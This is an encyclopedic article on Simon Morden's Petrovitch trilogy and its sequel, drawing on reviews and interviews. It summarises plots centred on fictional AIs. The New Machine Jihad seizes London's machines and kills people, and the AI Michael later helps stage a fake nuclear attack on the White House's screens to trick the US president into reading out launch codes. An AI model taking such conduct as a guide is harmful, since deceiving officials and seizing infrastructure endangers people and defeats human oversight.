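# Simon Morden's Samuil Petrovitch trilogy and its rogue AI, the New Machine Jihad

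## The author, the three books and their world

The Samuil Petrovitch trilogy, or Metrozone series, consists of the science fiction thrillers *Equations of Life*, *Theories of Flight* and *Degrees of Freedom*, by the English writer Simon Morden. Orbit published all three in 2011. They take place in an alternate version of the 2020s, in a walled and overcrowded London that has survived a wave of nuclear terrorism. The hero, Samuil Petrovitch, is a young Russian physicist with a failing heart. In the first book, an artificial intelligence calling itself the New Machine Jihad seizes the city's machines, and Petrovitch has to stop it. In the other two, he protects a sentient program called Michael. The trilogy as a whole won the Philip K. Dick Award, an American science fiction prize, in 2012.

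### Morden and the making of the books

Morden has a first degree in geology from Sheffield and a doctorate in geophysics from Newcastle. *Posts Tagged ‘Simon Morden’*, on the website of his publisher, Orbit Books, calls him "a bona fide rocket scientist" and one of the few science fiction writers to have held a piece of Mars. "Rocket scientist" is a loose term for a planetary geophysicist. He had also edited *Focus*, the writers' magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, and served as a judge for the Arthur C. Clarke Award. He told the magazine *SFX* in 2011, in an interview now online as GamesRadar's *NEW AUTHOR*, that he had spent thirteen years as a househusband looking after two children, and eight as a teaching assistant at the local primary school.

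Morden was already a published author when *Equations of Life* came out. By his own account, he wrote his first novel in 1990 and first got a short story into print eight years later. SF Encyclopedia's *Morden, Simon* lists that story, "Bell, Book and Candle" (1998), followed by a supernatural thriller, *Heart* (2001), a horror novella, *Another War* (2005), and *The Lost Art* (2007), a novel for teenagers about forbidden technology in a ruined, medieval future. *SFX* overlooked *Heart* when it introduced *Equations of Life* as his first published novel for adults.

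The setting predates the trilogy by almost a decade. In the acknowledgements to the first book, *Equations of Life*, Morden (2011) thanks Brian Hopkins, an American editor who ran an electronic publishing business well before the Kindle. Hopkins was collecting fantasy and horror stories "from the ends of the Earth". Morden reasoned that Britain would look exotic from America and kept sending him stories until he took one. The anthology grew into a series of five, and Morden appeared in all of them. He then pitched twenty linked stories about people caught up in religiously inspired nuclear terrorism.

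That collection was *Thy Kingdom Come*. Lone Wolf Publications first issued it in 2002 as a 153-page PDF on a multimedia CD, in 200 copies, according to the bibliographic site Author Wars. Morden later put the stories on his own website for free, and a revised hardback came out after the trilogy. According to the blurb on ReadersVibe, ten of the stories follow a boy growing up in Plainview, Nebraska, while political and social change darkens the country around him. The other ten move across Europe as fanatics set off nuclear weapons in the hope of bringing about the Second Coming. Morden told *SFX* that he used the events of these stories to set up *Equations of Life* and everything after it, though he admitted to some continuity problems that he might go back and fix.

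Morden had worked out this world's past in some detail before he began the novels, but not their plots. He said he knew where *Equations of Life* started and what happened next, and made up the rest as he went along. When he finished it, he had "absolutely no idea" how *Theories of Flight* would begin or where it would go, and the third book was barely a thought. He had still pitched a trilogy, partly because a publisher spending money on an unknown writer would rather have three books than one. Asked how he could pitch books whose plots he did not know, he said he "sort of made that bit up too". He called this a stupid way to write, but defended it by saying that his own curiosity about what came next would show on the page. He did control the chapters, keeping each to two to four thousand words, with something about to happen, happening or just over in every one.

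If Morden's account is right, he wrote the machine that attacks London in book one before he had settled what would happen to it in books two and three. This matters for anyone reading the trilogy as a single story about artificial intelligence.

Orbit bought world rights to all three novels and published them in consecutive months, April, May and June 2011, because it thought readers should not have to wait. Orbit Books announced in *THEORIES OF FLIGHT* (2011), a post of 18 May, that the second book was on sale worldwide and the third would follow in June.

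### Armageddon and the Metrozone

Morden gives the history of his world in scraps. One early reader, charlesdee (2012), in *Equations of Life*, a review on the site Worlds Without End, finished the first volume still hoping that the next two would explain what Armageddon had consisted of. The outline is clear enough, though. Armageddon is Morden's name for a short, intense period of nuclear terrorism between 2001 and 2007, in what he calls "an alternate future with an alternate past". Chris Hsiang, in Gizmodo's *“Equations of Life” is a horrorshow cyberpunk nostalgia trip to London*, describes fundamentalists of every kind on the rampage, with dirty bombs and coups that brought down whole nations and killed or displaced millions. The first novel opens in May, in 2025 by Hsiang's reckoning. (He puts Armageddon only a decade earlier; Morden's text has two decades, which fits the dates better.)

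All of Japan sank into the sea at around the same time, in what Hsiang describes as a devastating earthquake. The United States refused to help. Its government, known as Reconstruction, mixes religion with right-wing nationalism, and the Publishers Weekly review of *Equations of Life* calls the country a theocracy. America appears little in the first book, but the Japanese exiles in London resent its refusal, and by the third book the CIA is directly involved in the plot.

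Britain outside London has fallen into something close to anarchy. A short guide in Orbit Books' *Announcing THE PETROVITCH TRILOGY, now an eBook Omnibus!* (2013) explains how London escaped. During Armageddon, tens of thousands of refugees arrived each day by car, bicycle and train, and on foot, trying to find shelter before it rained because the rain might be radioactive. They built slums on every open space. When the population inside the M25, London's orbital motorway, had reached about 25 million, the authorities closed the last entry points and ringed the city with watchtowers, razor wire, motion detectors, armed guards and automatic guns. The enclosed city was called the Inzone, and later the London Metrozone. The guide describes the people left outside, in the OutZone, as "too crazy, too criminal or too slow" to get in. The novels call them Outies, and they return in the second book.

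To replace the slums, the city imported shipping containers already fitted with plumbing and wiring, and stacked them into towers. Petrovitch rents one of these "domiks", two metres by four, five floors up in the middle of Clapham Common. By 2025 a new class of the very rich has begun to build over the container towers. In Green Park, glass towers have already replaced the stacks, and private helicopters fly between the roofs. Hyde Park has deteriorated, and Brody (2011), *EQUATIONS OF LIFE by Simon Morden*, a review for the site MostlyFiction, describes it as a cesspool of the diseased, the dying and the dead. The refugees have sorted themselves by origin into what Morden calls "monocultural enclaves", and a train on the Underground announces its closing doors in eight languages.

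The city's people also no longer notice how much they depend on machines, and later in the book its cars and buildings start killing them. Petrovitch wakes to the hum of machines that generate power, pump, filter, heat and cool, and then tunes it out. On his way to work he passes traffic lights that control whole crowds, turnstiles that read the card in his pocket, and a scanner that compares every passenger's body and bags with a database of weapons and banned technology.

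### Petrovitch and the people around him

Samuil Petrovitch is twenty-two and about to finish a doctorate in physics at Imperial College. He grew up in St Petersburg, where fallout damaged his heart. An implant keeps it beating, but the implant is wearing out. He swears constantly, in Russian. He is also a fraud. Brody reports that he has no formal education and is hiding from Russian criminals whose money he stole. He lives in a container on Clapham Common because a student with no visible income would draw police attention in a smart neighbourhood, while among the poor he is one more immigrant. "Don't get involved" is the first rule of life in the Metrozone, and Petrovitch follows it more strictly than most.

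Sonja Oshicora makes him break it. She is seventeen and the only surviving child of Hamano Oshicora, who is perhaps the most powerful man in London. He runs the Oshicora corporation, a front for a revived yakuza. His private project is virtual Japan, which he is building on an enormously powerful quantum computer. It is a simulation of the drowned country that people will be able to enter, accurate down to the falling cherry petals. Oshicora's rival is Marchenkho, head of the Russian mob, whose men are nostalgic for Stalin.

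Sister Madeleine is nineteen, about two metres tall, and a member of the Order of Saint Joan, whose armed nuns protect priests in a city where churches come under attack. She wears armour under her habit, carries a very large automatic pistol and does not expect to reach twenty. Harry Chain, a detective inspector in the Metropolitan Police, is rumpled and cynical, like many fictional detectives, and knows both gangs better than he should. Pif, a Nigerian mathematician, shares Petrovitch's research at the university. She is working on quantum gravity, the attempt to fit gravity and quantum physics into one theory, and by the end of the first book she and Petrovitch have found equations that connect gravity with electromagnetism.

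### The kidnapping and the gang war

At the start of *Equations of Life*, Petrovitch collects a package from a courier at the café where he has his post sent. It holds a Random Access Terminal, or RAT, an expensive piece of hardware with some dubious uses. He puts it in his bag and takes the Underground into the centre. Near Green Park he notices a girl walking out of one of the towers, dressed like someone who ought to have bodyguards. A huge man picks her up and carries her towards a waiting car, and the crowd happens to push Petrovitch along in front of them. He recognises the kidnapping at once because he has seen one before "from the other side".

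Petrovitch could still step away, but he punches the man in the throat, takes the girl's hand and runs with her into the traffic. The kidnappers shoot at him through the crowd, and each time they miss, somebody else falls. His only explanation afterwards, quoted in the blog The Speculative Scotsman's *Book Review* (2011), is "Because I was being kind. Just once."

Rosie Oliver's SFcrowsnest review, *Equations Of Life (Metrozone Sequence Trilogy book 1) by Simon Morden*, gives the fullest account of what follows. Petrovitch and Sonja take refuge in a church, where Madeleine holds off the pursuers with her pistol and Petrovitch's heart gives out. During the attack, he points out to the kidnappers that Sonja has been pressing a panic button in her pendant for several minutes. The kidnappers run, and her father's security men, under an officer named Hijo, kill them outside the door. Petrovitch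 refuses to tell Sonja his name, both out of caution and because withholding it gets him an expensive ambulance and good doctors.

In hospital, Petrovitch orders a new heart, grown in a vat, and pays in cash. He claims the money comes from the foundation that funds his scholarship. Oliver does not believe him, and Brody's report of the stolen money suggests she is right. Chain arrives and tells him he has walked into a war between Oshicora and Marchenkho. Petrovitch wants nothing to do with either man and tries to go back to his ordinary life. The police have taken the RAT, which he had left with Madeleine. On the train home, a woman tries to kill him.

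Marchenkho has put a price on Petrovitch's head. Chain agrees to get the contract withdrawn but warns that the news will take time to reach every gunman who has heard of it. Petrovitch therefore asks Oshicora for a second contract, at twice the price, on whoever kills him, so that any assassin who collected Marchenkho's money would be worth double to the next one. The plan ties him to the person he most wanted to avoid. Oshicora takes a liking to him, offers to provide the new heart himself, and draws him into the work on virtual Japan.

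From here the gang war spreads across the city. Little in the book so far would be out of place in a contemporary crime novel, and charlesdee also noticed that Morden holds back most of the science fiction until the last act. Then a third party, the New Machine Jihad, joins the fighting, and neither the gangs nor the police know what it is.

### The later books and the editions

*Theories of Flight* picks up a few months later. Petrovitch has built a working anti-gravity device and married Madeleine, who has left her order. He is also hiding a sentient program on a secret server farm when the Outies invade the city, according to the publisher's summary (Hachette Book Group, *Theories of Flight*). *Degrees of Freedom* opens eleven months after that, with Petrovitch estranged from Madeleine and rebuilding London alongside Sonja. A clean-up crew opens a container and finds the last of the Armageddonists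 inside with a dirty bomb, and Petrovitch learns that one of his friends is working for the CIA (Simon Litten, *Degrees Of Freedom*, a review for New Zealand's science fiction association).

Morden returned to Petrovitch once more in *The Curve of the Earth* (2013). Petrovitch, by now more machine than man, goes looking for his missing adopted daughter. The Freezone, the part of London being rebuilt in *Degrees of Freedom*, has grown into a worldwide collective whose enemy is Reconstruction America. The publisher promoted the book with a mock interview, which appears in a later batch of Orbit Books' *Posts Tagged ‘Simon Morden’*. In it, Petrovitch predicts that Reconstruction will collapse within a hundred years and says the Freezone can wait.

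An ebook omnibus of the trilogy went on sale on 1 March 2013, the same month as the sequel, according to Hachette UK's *The Petrovitch Trilogy*. The release date of the paperback omnibus is uncertain. The Portobello Bookshop's *The Petrovitch Trilogy* lists a 1,088-page edition for 25 December 2025, with a warning of delay from the supplier, and *Petrovitch Trilogy*, from the Swedish bookseller Bokus, lists it as forthcoming. The most recent edition listed as in stock is the American ebook of the first novel, dated 24 September 2024 in Barnes & Noble's *Equations of Life*.

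## How the New Machine Jihad arises, attacks London and is stopped

The third party in the gang war is an artificial intelligence that probably comes from Oshicora's own computer. Early reviewers were careful not to reveal this. Chris Hsiang, writing for Gizmodo, asked what the New Machine Jihad was but didn't answer. Robin Leggett, reviewing *Equations of Life* for the British site The Bookbag, stopped summarising soon after the rescue to avoid spoiling the plot. The best sources on what the machine is are later readers, who were less careful about spoilers, and reviewers of the second novel, who could hardly avoid the subject.

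### Virtual Japan

Morden shows what Oshicora has lost before introducing him. In the novel's first chapter, a Japanese woman, "hollow-eyed with loss", stands beside Petrovitch on the Underground platform with Hello Kitty and the Rising Sun on display. Oshicora creates Virtual Japan in response to that loss.

Hsiang calls the simulation fully immersive, so Oshicora's quantum computer must simulate an entire country in fine detail and keep it running around the people who enter it. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and can solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary one. Morden seems to have left the engineering vague. Leggett thought the virtual world one of the book's more interesting ideas but complained that Morden never explained what lay underneath it. Morden told GamesRadar that even made-up science has to be consistent with itself and fit what scientists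 already know, though he admitted that the series contains some "outrageously leftfield experiments".

Oshicora may want more than a memorial that people can visit. SF Encyclopedia traces most of the intrigues in the series to a complex scheme to re-found Japan, and notes that exiles who long to win back a lost country are common in Japanese science fiction. But the entry covers all four novels and does not separate Oshicora's plans from anyone else's.

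Hsiang writes that Petrovitch would rather have no patron and joins the project mainly for protection from the Russian mob. He is sick and needs bodyguards when he comes to the most powerful computer in London.

### What the Jihad is

Kelly Cipera's 2011 *Book Review* for the site Fandomania describes the Jihad as an AI, backed by a "mega computer", that takes over every machine in the city. Denise, a Goodreads reader, listed "Quantum AI" first among the novel's attractions in 2016, and the only quantum computer the reviewers mention is Oshicora's. Ric, another Goodreads reader, had made the connection explicit in 2013, describing a virtual Japan "run by AI shogun" that wreaks havoc on the real world.

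Ric's list of characters also includes the shogun's ninja daughter. This must be Sonja, whose father is Oshicora, so Ric's shogun is somehow both the crime boss and the AI. The program could be a copy of Oshicora or something that arose in his computer and took over his role, and Ric's shorthand fits either.

The later books give two independent reasons, besides Ric's summary, to think that the Jihad began in Oshicora's machine. tzerisle's blog review *Degrees of Freedom by Simon Morden* (2011) places Michael, the AI of the sequels, under the rubble of Oshicora Tower, which the Americans have destroyed. Orbit Books describe the program that Petrovitch shelters in the second novel as the one that nearly destroyed the Metrozone.

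The attack seems more likely to have been an accident than a plot. Neither Oshicora nor anyone else orders it in any of these accounts. Oshicora lives and does business in London, and his daughter is there too, so he has little reason to wreck the city. In the second book, *Theories of Flight*, the CIA suspects that the Jihad could serve as a new weapon, but the reviewer charlesdee adds that only Petrovitch fully understands what it was.

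The Jihad might still have aims of its own. A shogun was a military ruler, so if Ric chose the word carefully, the Jihad is governing virtual Japan and has carried its campaign outside. The attack would then be connected to Oshicora's dream of a restored country. This is a fairly weak inference from one reader's summary and an encyclopedia entry. Brody finished the novel still wondering whether artificial intelligence would turn out to be benign or a Frankenstein's monster, so the first book evidently leaves the machine's character open.

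### The Long Night

Speculiction's *Review of Equations of Life by Simon Morden* (2016) describes the earliest sign of trouble as a series of strange messages on Petrovitch's mobile. Hsiang, however, was amused that such an accomplished hacker does not even have a phone. The two accounts may describe different parts of the story. In the first chapter, Petrovitch takes a call through a screen glued to his wall, on a number he will discard after a single use. People can reach him only briefly and when he allows it, so anything that sent him uninvited messages would have had to get round those precautions.

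At this stage the Jihad could be mistaken for another faction. Oshicora's men, Marchenkho's men and a third gang, which Leggett places on the Paradise housing estates, are fighting over the city, and Hsiang counts the police as a fourth. Orbit's summary, reproduced on Goodreads, presents the threats as an equation in which the Russian mobsters, the Yakuza and "something called the New Machine Jihad" add up to one dead Petrovitch.

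Then the machines begin to kill people. Morden prepares for this in the opening pages, where automatic systems help keep the inhabitants alive. Barriers run along the edge of the Underground platform, and their electromagnetic locks release only when a train has stopped. Without them, he writes, mangled corpses would have choked the track. Cars sound collision warnings as Petrovitch and Sonja run between them. A program that controlled all these systems would hardly need weapons to kill people. By the later chapters, Hsiang reports, the automated cars and even the buildings are "out for blood".

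Leggett describes two of the larger disasters. One is a train crash that reminded Leggett of the crash at Hatfield, north of London, in October 2000, when an express derailed on a broken rail and four people died. The other is a drone that flies into a high-rise building, like the planes in the September 11, 2001 attacks. Leggett does not say who caused either disaster, but the Jihad is the obvious suspect, since Cipera says it controls every machine in the city.

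The biggest machines appear in the final act, where charlesdee reports sentient AIs and marauding "technobots" as tall as construction cranes. In *Simon Morden* (2011), an interview from the month of publication, Falcata Times asked Morden how he would sell the novel to somebody in a bookshop. His long list of attractions ended with "Stalin lookalikes and giant fighting robots".

The worst damage to Petrovitch personally comes when refrigeration fails across the Metrozone and the hearts that hospitals have stored for transplant rot. Brody mentions this as one example of the collapse of the city's infrastructure, but it takes away the cure Petrovitch has been waiting for since his first day in hospital. His implant includes a defibrillator, which restarts his heart with an electric shock, and Denise lost count of how many times he dies.

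The number of other deaths is uncertain. L., a Goodreads reader, guessed "probably millions". The Speculative Scotsman's *Book Review* found real horror in the second half and credited Morden with refusing to treat bystanders as mere collateral damage. Leggett was less convinced, noting that the gridlocked traffic and crowds seem to "mysteriously evaporate" as the story goes on.

Cipera calls *Equations of Life* a book about "an AI that doesn't realize its full power" but does not explain the phrase. If power means control over machines, the plot contradicts this description, because the Jihad takes over all of London and runs trains, cars, buildings and enormous robots. The description works better if Cipera meant that the AI barely understands itself or what it is doing to people. Ivan Bogdanov, reviewing the second novel on Goodreads in Bulgarian, described an AI that is only then beginning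 to become aware of itself. Such a program could do all the damage of the Long Night without grasping what the damage meant. But charlesdee already calls the AIs of the first book sentient, and "out for blood" suggests malice, so Cipera's phrase is at best half right.

### Petrovitch against the machine

Hsiang writes that Petrovitch would rather fake his death and run, or go back to the university and finish his theory with Pif. He stays, and Brody describes him running around the city while people shoot and beat him, trying to stop the Jihad and save Sonja from her kidnappers. The first kidnapping ended in the early chapters, so somebody has presumably taken her again.

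He is also badly equipped. His heart keeps stopping, and although he is a hacker fighting a computer, he can never find a secure network connection. He reminded Hsiang of the hero of Neal Stephenson's *Anathem*, who sets out to save the world with a protractor and some string.

Petrovitch says he is good at planning because he has played computer strategy games since infancy, in a passage quoted by Andrey S., a Goodreads reader who disliked the book. Auggy, who gave up on the novel about seventy per cent of the way through, notes that Petrovitch has also read *The Art of War*. Both readers found this ridiculous. The games come from Morden's own life, as he told Falcata Times that he relaxes with *Total War* and *Civilization*. He also said that Petrovitch can take the most hare-brained scheme imaginable and regard it as "a sure-fire plan".

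Petrovitch's most dependable ally is Madeleine. Scott Holstad (2015), on Goodreads, recalls her helping him defeat the Jihad but doesn't say how. An American ally is much less dependable. Hsiang counts an expatriate American programmer among the "tenuous allies" and suspects him of a past as dark as Petrovitch's, while Cipera mentions Sorenson, an American businessman in an impossible position. They evidently mean the same man. In charlesdee's review, a loutish American is ready to kill Petrovitch, who talks back because he knows there is a loaded Beretta in the torn lining of his jacket, though he still has to get it out. Ric lists an American Reconstructionist as the villain, so the alliance ends badly if this is Sorenson as well.

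Harriet Klausner is the only reviewer who offers any explanation of how Petrovitch wins. In *Simon Morden, Theories of Flight*, she writes that his "math skills" saved the Metrozone from the Long Night. This fits his being a physicist, but she summarizes the first book in half a sentence before reviewing the second, and does not say what he calculated.

Desmond Reid (2016), on Goodreads, states that the Jihad "didn't die" and that Petrovitch secretly kept it alive on a server farm, so he did not simply destroy it, although he may have used force. He could have persuaded it to stop, offered it something, or beaten it and kept what was left. Klausner has the computer hidden "under his control", which suggests captivity, though the same program's fighting at his side in the next book seems more consistent with an agreement. The reviews do not settle how he stopped it, because none describes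 the decisive exchange between Petrovitch and the Jihad.

The novel ends in a hospital. Petrovitch is still waiting for a heart, Madeleine has gone to look for one, and Sonja sits guard in his room with a sword across her knees. Brody did not know whether Petrovitch would live. He survives, and by the second book he has an artificial heart in place of the living one that the Jihad's attack had prevented him from getting.

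Characters in the later books call the attack the Long Night. According to Litten's review of *Theories of Flight*, London is recovering "ever so slowly" about six months later. The world now knows about the Jihad and considers it mad and dangerous. Some foreign powers want to strike at whatever remains of it, even if this means destroying the Metrozone too. According to Orbit, the Outies see the ruined city centre as the chance they have been waiting for.

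### The dispute over the name

Leggett, who claimed not to be easily offended, objected to the word "jihad". The Arabic word means striving, and Muslims use it for inner moral effort as well as armed struggle, but in English it usually means holy war. Leggett asked why a machine uprising had this name in a world with "no mention of Arab or Islamic influence", and found it "gratuitously sensationalist". The train crash and the drone made it worse, since Morden appeared to be borrowing from real disasters to enliven scenes the plot did not need.

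One part of the complaint is slightly overstated. The Underground train announces its closing doors in several languages, including Urdu, the national language of Pakistan, so Muslims evidently live in Morden's London. But Arabic is not among those languages, and a recorded announcement is a weak basis for the name of the book's main threat.

A better defence is that Morden's characters have grown up in the wreckage left by religious terrorists, so holy war would be the first comparison to occur to them when something set about destroying the Metrozone. But those terrorists hoped for the Second Coming, which is a Christian idea, and survivors named the catastrophe Armageddon, after the last battle in the Book of Revelation. By that logic the machines ought to have had a Christian name. Morden knows this vocabulary well. According to his Goodreads biography, he regularly speaks on faith and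 fiction at Greenbelt, a Christian arts festival.

The AI may have chosen its own name. Justin, in a 2011 Goodreads review, refers to a mysterious entity "calling itself" the New Machine Jihad. If it did name itself, the lack of Muslims in the plot is less of a problem, because a computer could have found the word "jihad" anywhere in the records of the previous century, though the reader would still want to know why it chose that word.

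Morden did not discuss the choice of name in his interviews with *SFX* and Falcata Times, but it has a precedent in science fiction. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), the Butlerian Jihad is an ancient war in which humans destroyed all thinking machines. Morden certainly knew the book, since he mentioned it to Falcata Times as one of two models for a space opera he planned to write. A "New Machine Jihad", in which machines make war on humans, reads very much like a reversal of Herbert's idea, and a science fiction audience in 2011 might have thought of *Dune* before Islam.

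## Michael, the AI that Petrovitch protects

Michael is the AI at the centre of *Theories of Flight* and *Degrees of Freedom*. In *Theories of Flight*, Petrovitch hides it on a server farm, and according to Orbit Books it is the program that nearly destroyed the Metrozone. But in Orbit's summary of *Degrees of Freedom*, which came out a month later, the New Machine Jihad is calling again: "But Petrovitch killed it. Didn't he?" Either Michael is the Jihad and Petrovitch never killed it, or they are separate AIs.

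### One program or two

Morden clears up most of this in a few lines of dialogue in *The Curve of the Earth*. In 2034, Petrovitch is taking FBI agent Joseph Newcomen through London in a car that is driving itself at his request. "I am the New Machine Jihad," Petrovitch jokes. Newcomen says he thought the Jihad was "that computer". Petrovitch replies that the computer has a name, Michael, and that the Jihad was "originally its evil twin".

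Desmond Reid, the Goodreads reader who wrote that the Jihad "didn't die", calls Michael a "secret cloned A.I." in the same review. Petrovitch therefore probably kept a copy of the program, a twin that is a separate individual, and destroyed the version that was attacking the city. Both of Orbit's summaries would then be true, and he would have killed the Jihad at the end of the first book. The joke in the car is also partly true, since Petrovitch can now do to London's traffic what the Jihad did. Another Goodreads reader saw this starting in the second book, where the Jihad returns "under human management, sort of".

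It is harder to say why the twins turned out so differently. Morden seems more interested in upbringing than in engineering. In the sequel, Michael attributes the differences between Petrovitch and Newcomen to their early lives. Petrovitch grew up with a failing heart, whereas Newcomen came out of a vat, grew up on an automatic farm and has hardly felt pain. The same reasoning could apply to two copies of a program, one of which had Petrovitch for company. This is a slightly sentimental inference, but Petrovitch behaves as if he believes it.

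Michael is good company by 2034. He calls Petrovitch "Sasha", appears beside him as a pale figure in dark clothes, and pats him on the shoulder through an interface in Petrovitch's brain. He hesitates only when speaking about important human matters. When Petrovitch has to tell Madeleine something she will hate, Michael wishes him luck and leaves him to it.

### The CIA, the Outies and the missiles

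Reviewers of *Theories of Flight* disagree about what the Americans want with whatever is left of the Jihad. According to charlesdee, the CIA hopes to get a weapon, while Reid thinks the agency wants to permanently stop whoever caused the Long Night. Both may be right, because an agency that failed to capture the program could still decide to destroy it.

Scott Holstad gives the fullest summary of the plot. Petrovitch has just demonstrated anti-gravity when he hears that Madeleine, now a soldier, has been shot. She recovers quickly and returns to the front. The detective Harry Chain warns Petrovitch that CIA agents have entered the city to look for the technology behind the Jihad, and dies soon afterwards. Then about 200,000 Outies attack. Petrovitch crosses London to find his wife and ends up on the wrong side of the city, surrounded by Outies, with explosives on every bridge.

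Petrovitch gets out of this by taking over the city's army, with Michael doing the calculations. They borrow the computing power from Wall Street and the US government, whose agents are hunting them. People still do most of the fighting. Sonja now leads half a million Nikkeijin, people of Japanese descent living abroad. Valentina, who used to kill for Marchenkho, joins Petrovitch. So does Lucy, a fourteen-year-old schoolgirl whose parents left her behind, and he later adopts her.

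The CIA uses the invasion as cover. In *The Curve of the Earth*, Petrovitch accuses an American official named Auden of leading an assassination squad into the Metrozone behind the Outies. His source is Tabletop, a former CIA agent who changed sides and still goes by her code name. The squad killed several of his friends and kidnapped Madeleine, whom he rescued.

The defence succeeds, but many people die. Ten years later Petrovitch walks Newcomen through a London cemetery, past rows of headstones from May 2024, the month of the Long Night, and then past a "vast field" from that November. The war seems to have killed even more people than the Jihad did. (The dates on the headstones put the first novel a year earlier than Hsiang reckoned.)

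The Americans fire cruise missiles at the Oshicora Tower and bring it down on top of Michael. He has evidently left the server farm by then, because Marina, a Bulgarian reader on Goodreads, places him in the Jihad's former quantum computer, beneath the tower. He had been running a battle on other people's machines, but now he is alone in a vault, on batteries.

### Three hundred and forty-eight days

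*Degrees of Freedom* begins on top of the rubble. Petrovitch has climbed it at the same time every day for 348 days, by a route he has programmed into his artificial eyes. At the summit he picks up an object and throws it down the side. Today it is the seat of a pink plastic chair. On the first day only Lucy, Tabletop and Valentina watched, in driving rain. Now thousands come, and cameras stream the climb around the world. Six weeks ago he accidentally hit somebody with part of a desk, and he doesn't know what to make of the victim coming back the next day in a bandage, with shining eyes.

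This time Father John, the priest who married Petrovitch and Madeleine, is climbing up the other side to talk to him. He considers the ritual useless, because Petrovitch will be dead before he digs Michael out by hand and has not even lobbied the European Union or the United Nations. Petrovitch asks whether it is the priest who turns bread and wine into body and blood. Father John says that the Holy Spirit does. When Petrovitch asks why he says the words, then, he replies that the words are important. Petrovitch thinks this also answers the question about the chair. But the priest has the better argument, since he believes that the sacraments save people, and throwing furniture off a heap has saved nobody. The daily climb has, however, kept Michael in the public eye for almost a year.

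Father John then explains that he has come because the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office that succeeded the Inquisition, wants to know whether Michael is alive and, if so, whether he has a soul. Since the Long Night, its members have been debating what it would mean if an AI could think creatively and independently, feel empathy, or act with generosity and compassion. They have turned these questions into a protocol, which the Pope approved the night before. Father John compares it to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, but the protocol measures "animus" instead of intelligence. If Michael passes, every Catholic will have a moral duty to help free him.

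The offer is a serious one, because Petrovitch has got nowhere in eleven months and the Church could give him a vast number of helpers, many of them with votes and some with diggers. He refuses before the priest has finished explaining what the Congregation wants. He doesn't care whether "a bunch of old men" think Michael has a soul or deserves to be free, and says of Michael, "He is my friend, and I will not let him die."

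Petrovitch objects to the condition. The Church would owe Michael a rescue only if he passed, so if he failed, Catholics would have no duty to save him and everybody else would have an excuse to leave him there. Petrovitch already feels bound to save him, whatever the result. He has corrected Father John for the same reason, answering "Not what. Who." when the priest referred to "what's trapped under here".

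This argument has a large gap. Petrovitch owes Michael help as a friend, but friendship gives a stranger in Brazil or Poland no reason to pick up a shovel, and the Church was offering one. He also answers on behalf of Michael, who might have liked to take the test and whose batteries are running down. He is not entirely calm, either. When the priest lets slip that he has heard something about Michael from Lucy, Petrovitch threatens to gut him with a rusty spoon if he goes near her.

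"Your cooperation is not necessary," Father John calls after him. Petrovitch eventually changes his mind. According to tzerisle, he decides that Michael will have to convince the Church that a machine can have a soul, but tzerisle was disappointed that the conversation takes place offstage. Radi Radev, another Bulgarian reviewer, writes that the Vatican is preparing to declare Michael alive. This reminded Radev of Robert Silverberg's story "Good News from the Vatican" (1971), in which the cardinals elect a robot pope.

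### The false Jihad and the real bomb

The Jihad's "calling" turns out to be a trick. According to Holstad, Petrovitch is inspecting the Armageddonist's bomb in its shipping container when a gang breaks his arm and takes the bomb. He then receives a video in which masked men threaten to set it off unless they get the New Machine Jihad back. London has a cult that worships the Jihad, so he goes there first and runs into CIA gunmen. Later he and his friends stop a suspicious van, take the bomb apart and find that it is fake.

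Sonja is behind it. Petrovitch had let her run the Freezone, and she has publicly accused him of stealing the bomb. He walks through her guards to her office, betting that she loves him too much to have him shot. She tells him that the CIA came to her months ago and demanded his head, and that she could think of no other way to keep him busy and out of its reach. The masked men and their demand were evidently part of this plan, and nothing suggests that the Jihad ever called anybody. As he leaves, she shoots herself. Ten years later, at her grave, he tells Newcomen that she tried to save him but "didn't give me a choice".

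By this time Michael is free. According to charlesdee, Petrovitch and Madeleine reach him through a tunnel, fifteen metres below the ruins, that they cut with miniature black holes. They can't carry the computer out, so they send Michael to other machines through an Al Jazeera satellite. Petrovitch had feared that Michael would go mad in the dark. One Goodreads reader liked that idea but thought nothing in the book made it seem a real possibility, and Holstad says Michael helps to run things as soon as he is out.

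The Americans do have a real nuclear bomb. Five CIA agents set out to destroy Petrovitch, Michael and the Freezone with it, and the last two reach the vault after Michael has left. Madeleine shuts them in, and Petrovitch collapses the ruins on top of them. This contains part of the blast, but the explosion still flattens houses and bridges and spreads radiation. Alvaro Zinos-Amaro notes in his Strange Horizons review of the sequel that Petrovitch holds President Mackensie responsible for the bomb and the assassins.

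Petrovitch takes his revenge by telephone, with Michael's help. He rings the White House while its screens show a fake nuclear attack, with hundreds of missiles coming from Russia, China and Europe and cities vanishing from the map. President Mackensie calls for his launch codes and starts to read them out. Petrovitch asks what he would do if none of it were real, and warns him that reading out the rest will give Petrovitch the codes. Mackensie finishes reading them. Then one of his aides rings a brother in Colorado, which the screens show as hit, and the brother laughs. Petrovitch now has the codes and a recording that will end Mackensie's career, and Mackensie resigns.

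tzerisle enjoyed this as payback of a "relatively nonviolent" kind. Nobody dies, but Michael and Petrovitch have given a frightened man with a nuclear arsenal every reason to use it, and he tried.

### Committee number 4,792

By 2034 London has its local government back, and the Freezone collective has its "mother dome" in Cork. Petrovitch thinks of the collective as an "AI-administered co-operative". Its members wear links to one another and to Michael. In his mock interview for Orbit Books, Petrovitch assumes that America will annihilate the Freezone, including Michael, as soon as it thinks it can get away with it.

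Morden shows how the collective makes decisions in the first chapter of *The Curve of the Earth*. Lucy, now twenty-four and a scientist, has been out of contact in northern Alaska for more than fifty-eight hours. Petrovitch wants to act at once, but the Freezone's rules require an "ad-hoc", a temporary committee that meets over the links. Michael polls the collective and picks five people for their expertise and wisdom:

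- Mohammed al-Ghazi, a Berber in the Sahara
- Stephan Moltzman, whom Petrovitch knows only by his high reputation score
- Jessica Levantine, a grandmother who knits
- Gracious Mendelane, who urges caution throughout
- Tabletop, who is practically Lucy's sister

Petrovitch privately questions the last choice, since Tabletop won't even pretend to be impartial. Michael tells him he has no say in who sits on the committee. Then he gives the five the bare facts and asks what resources they want to commit, and whether they want to ask the Americans for help or insist on it.

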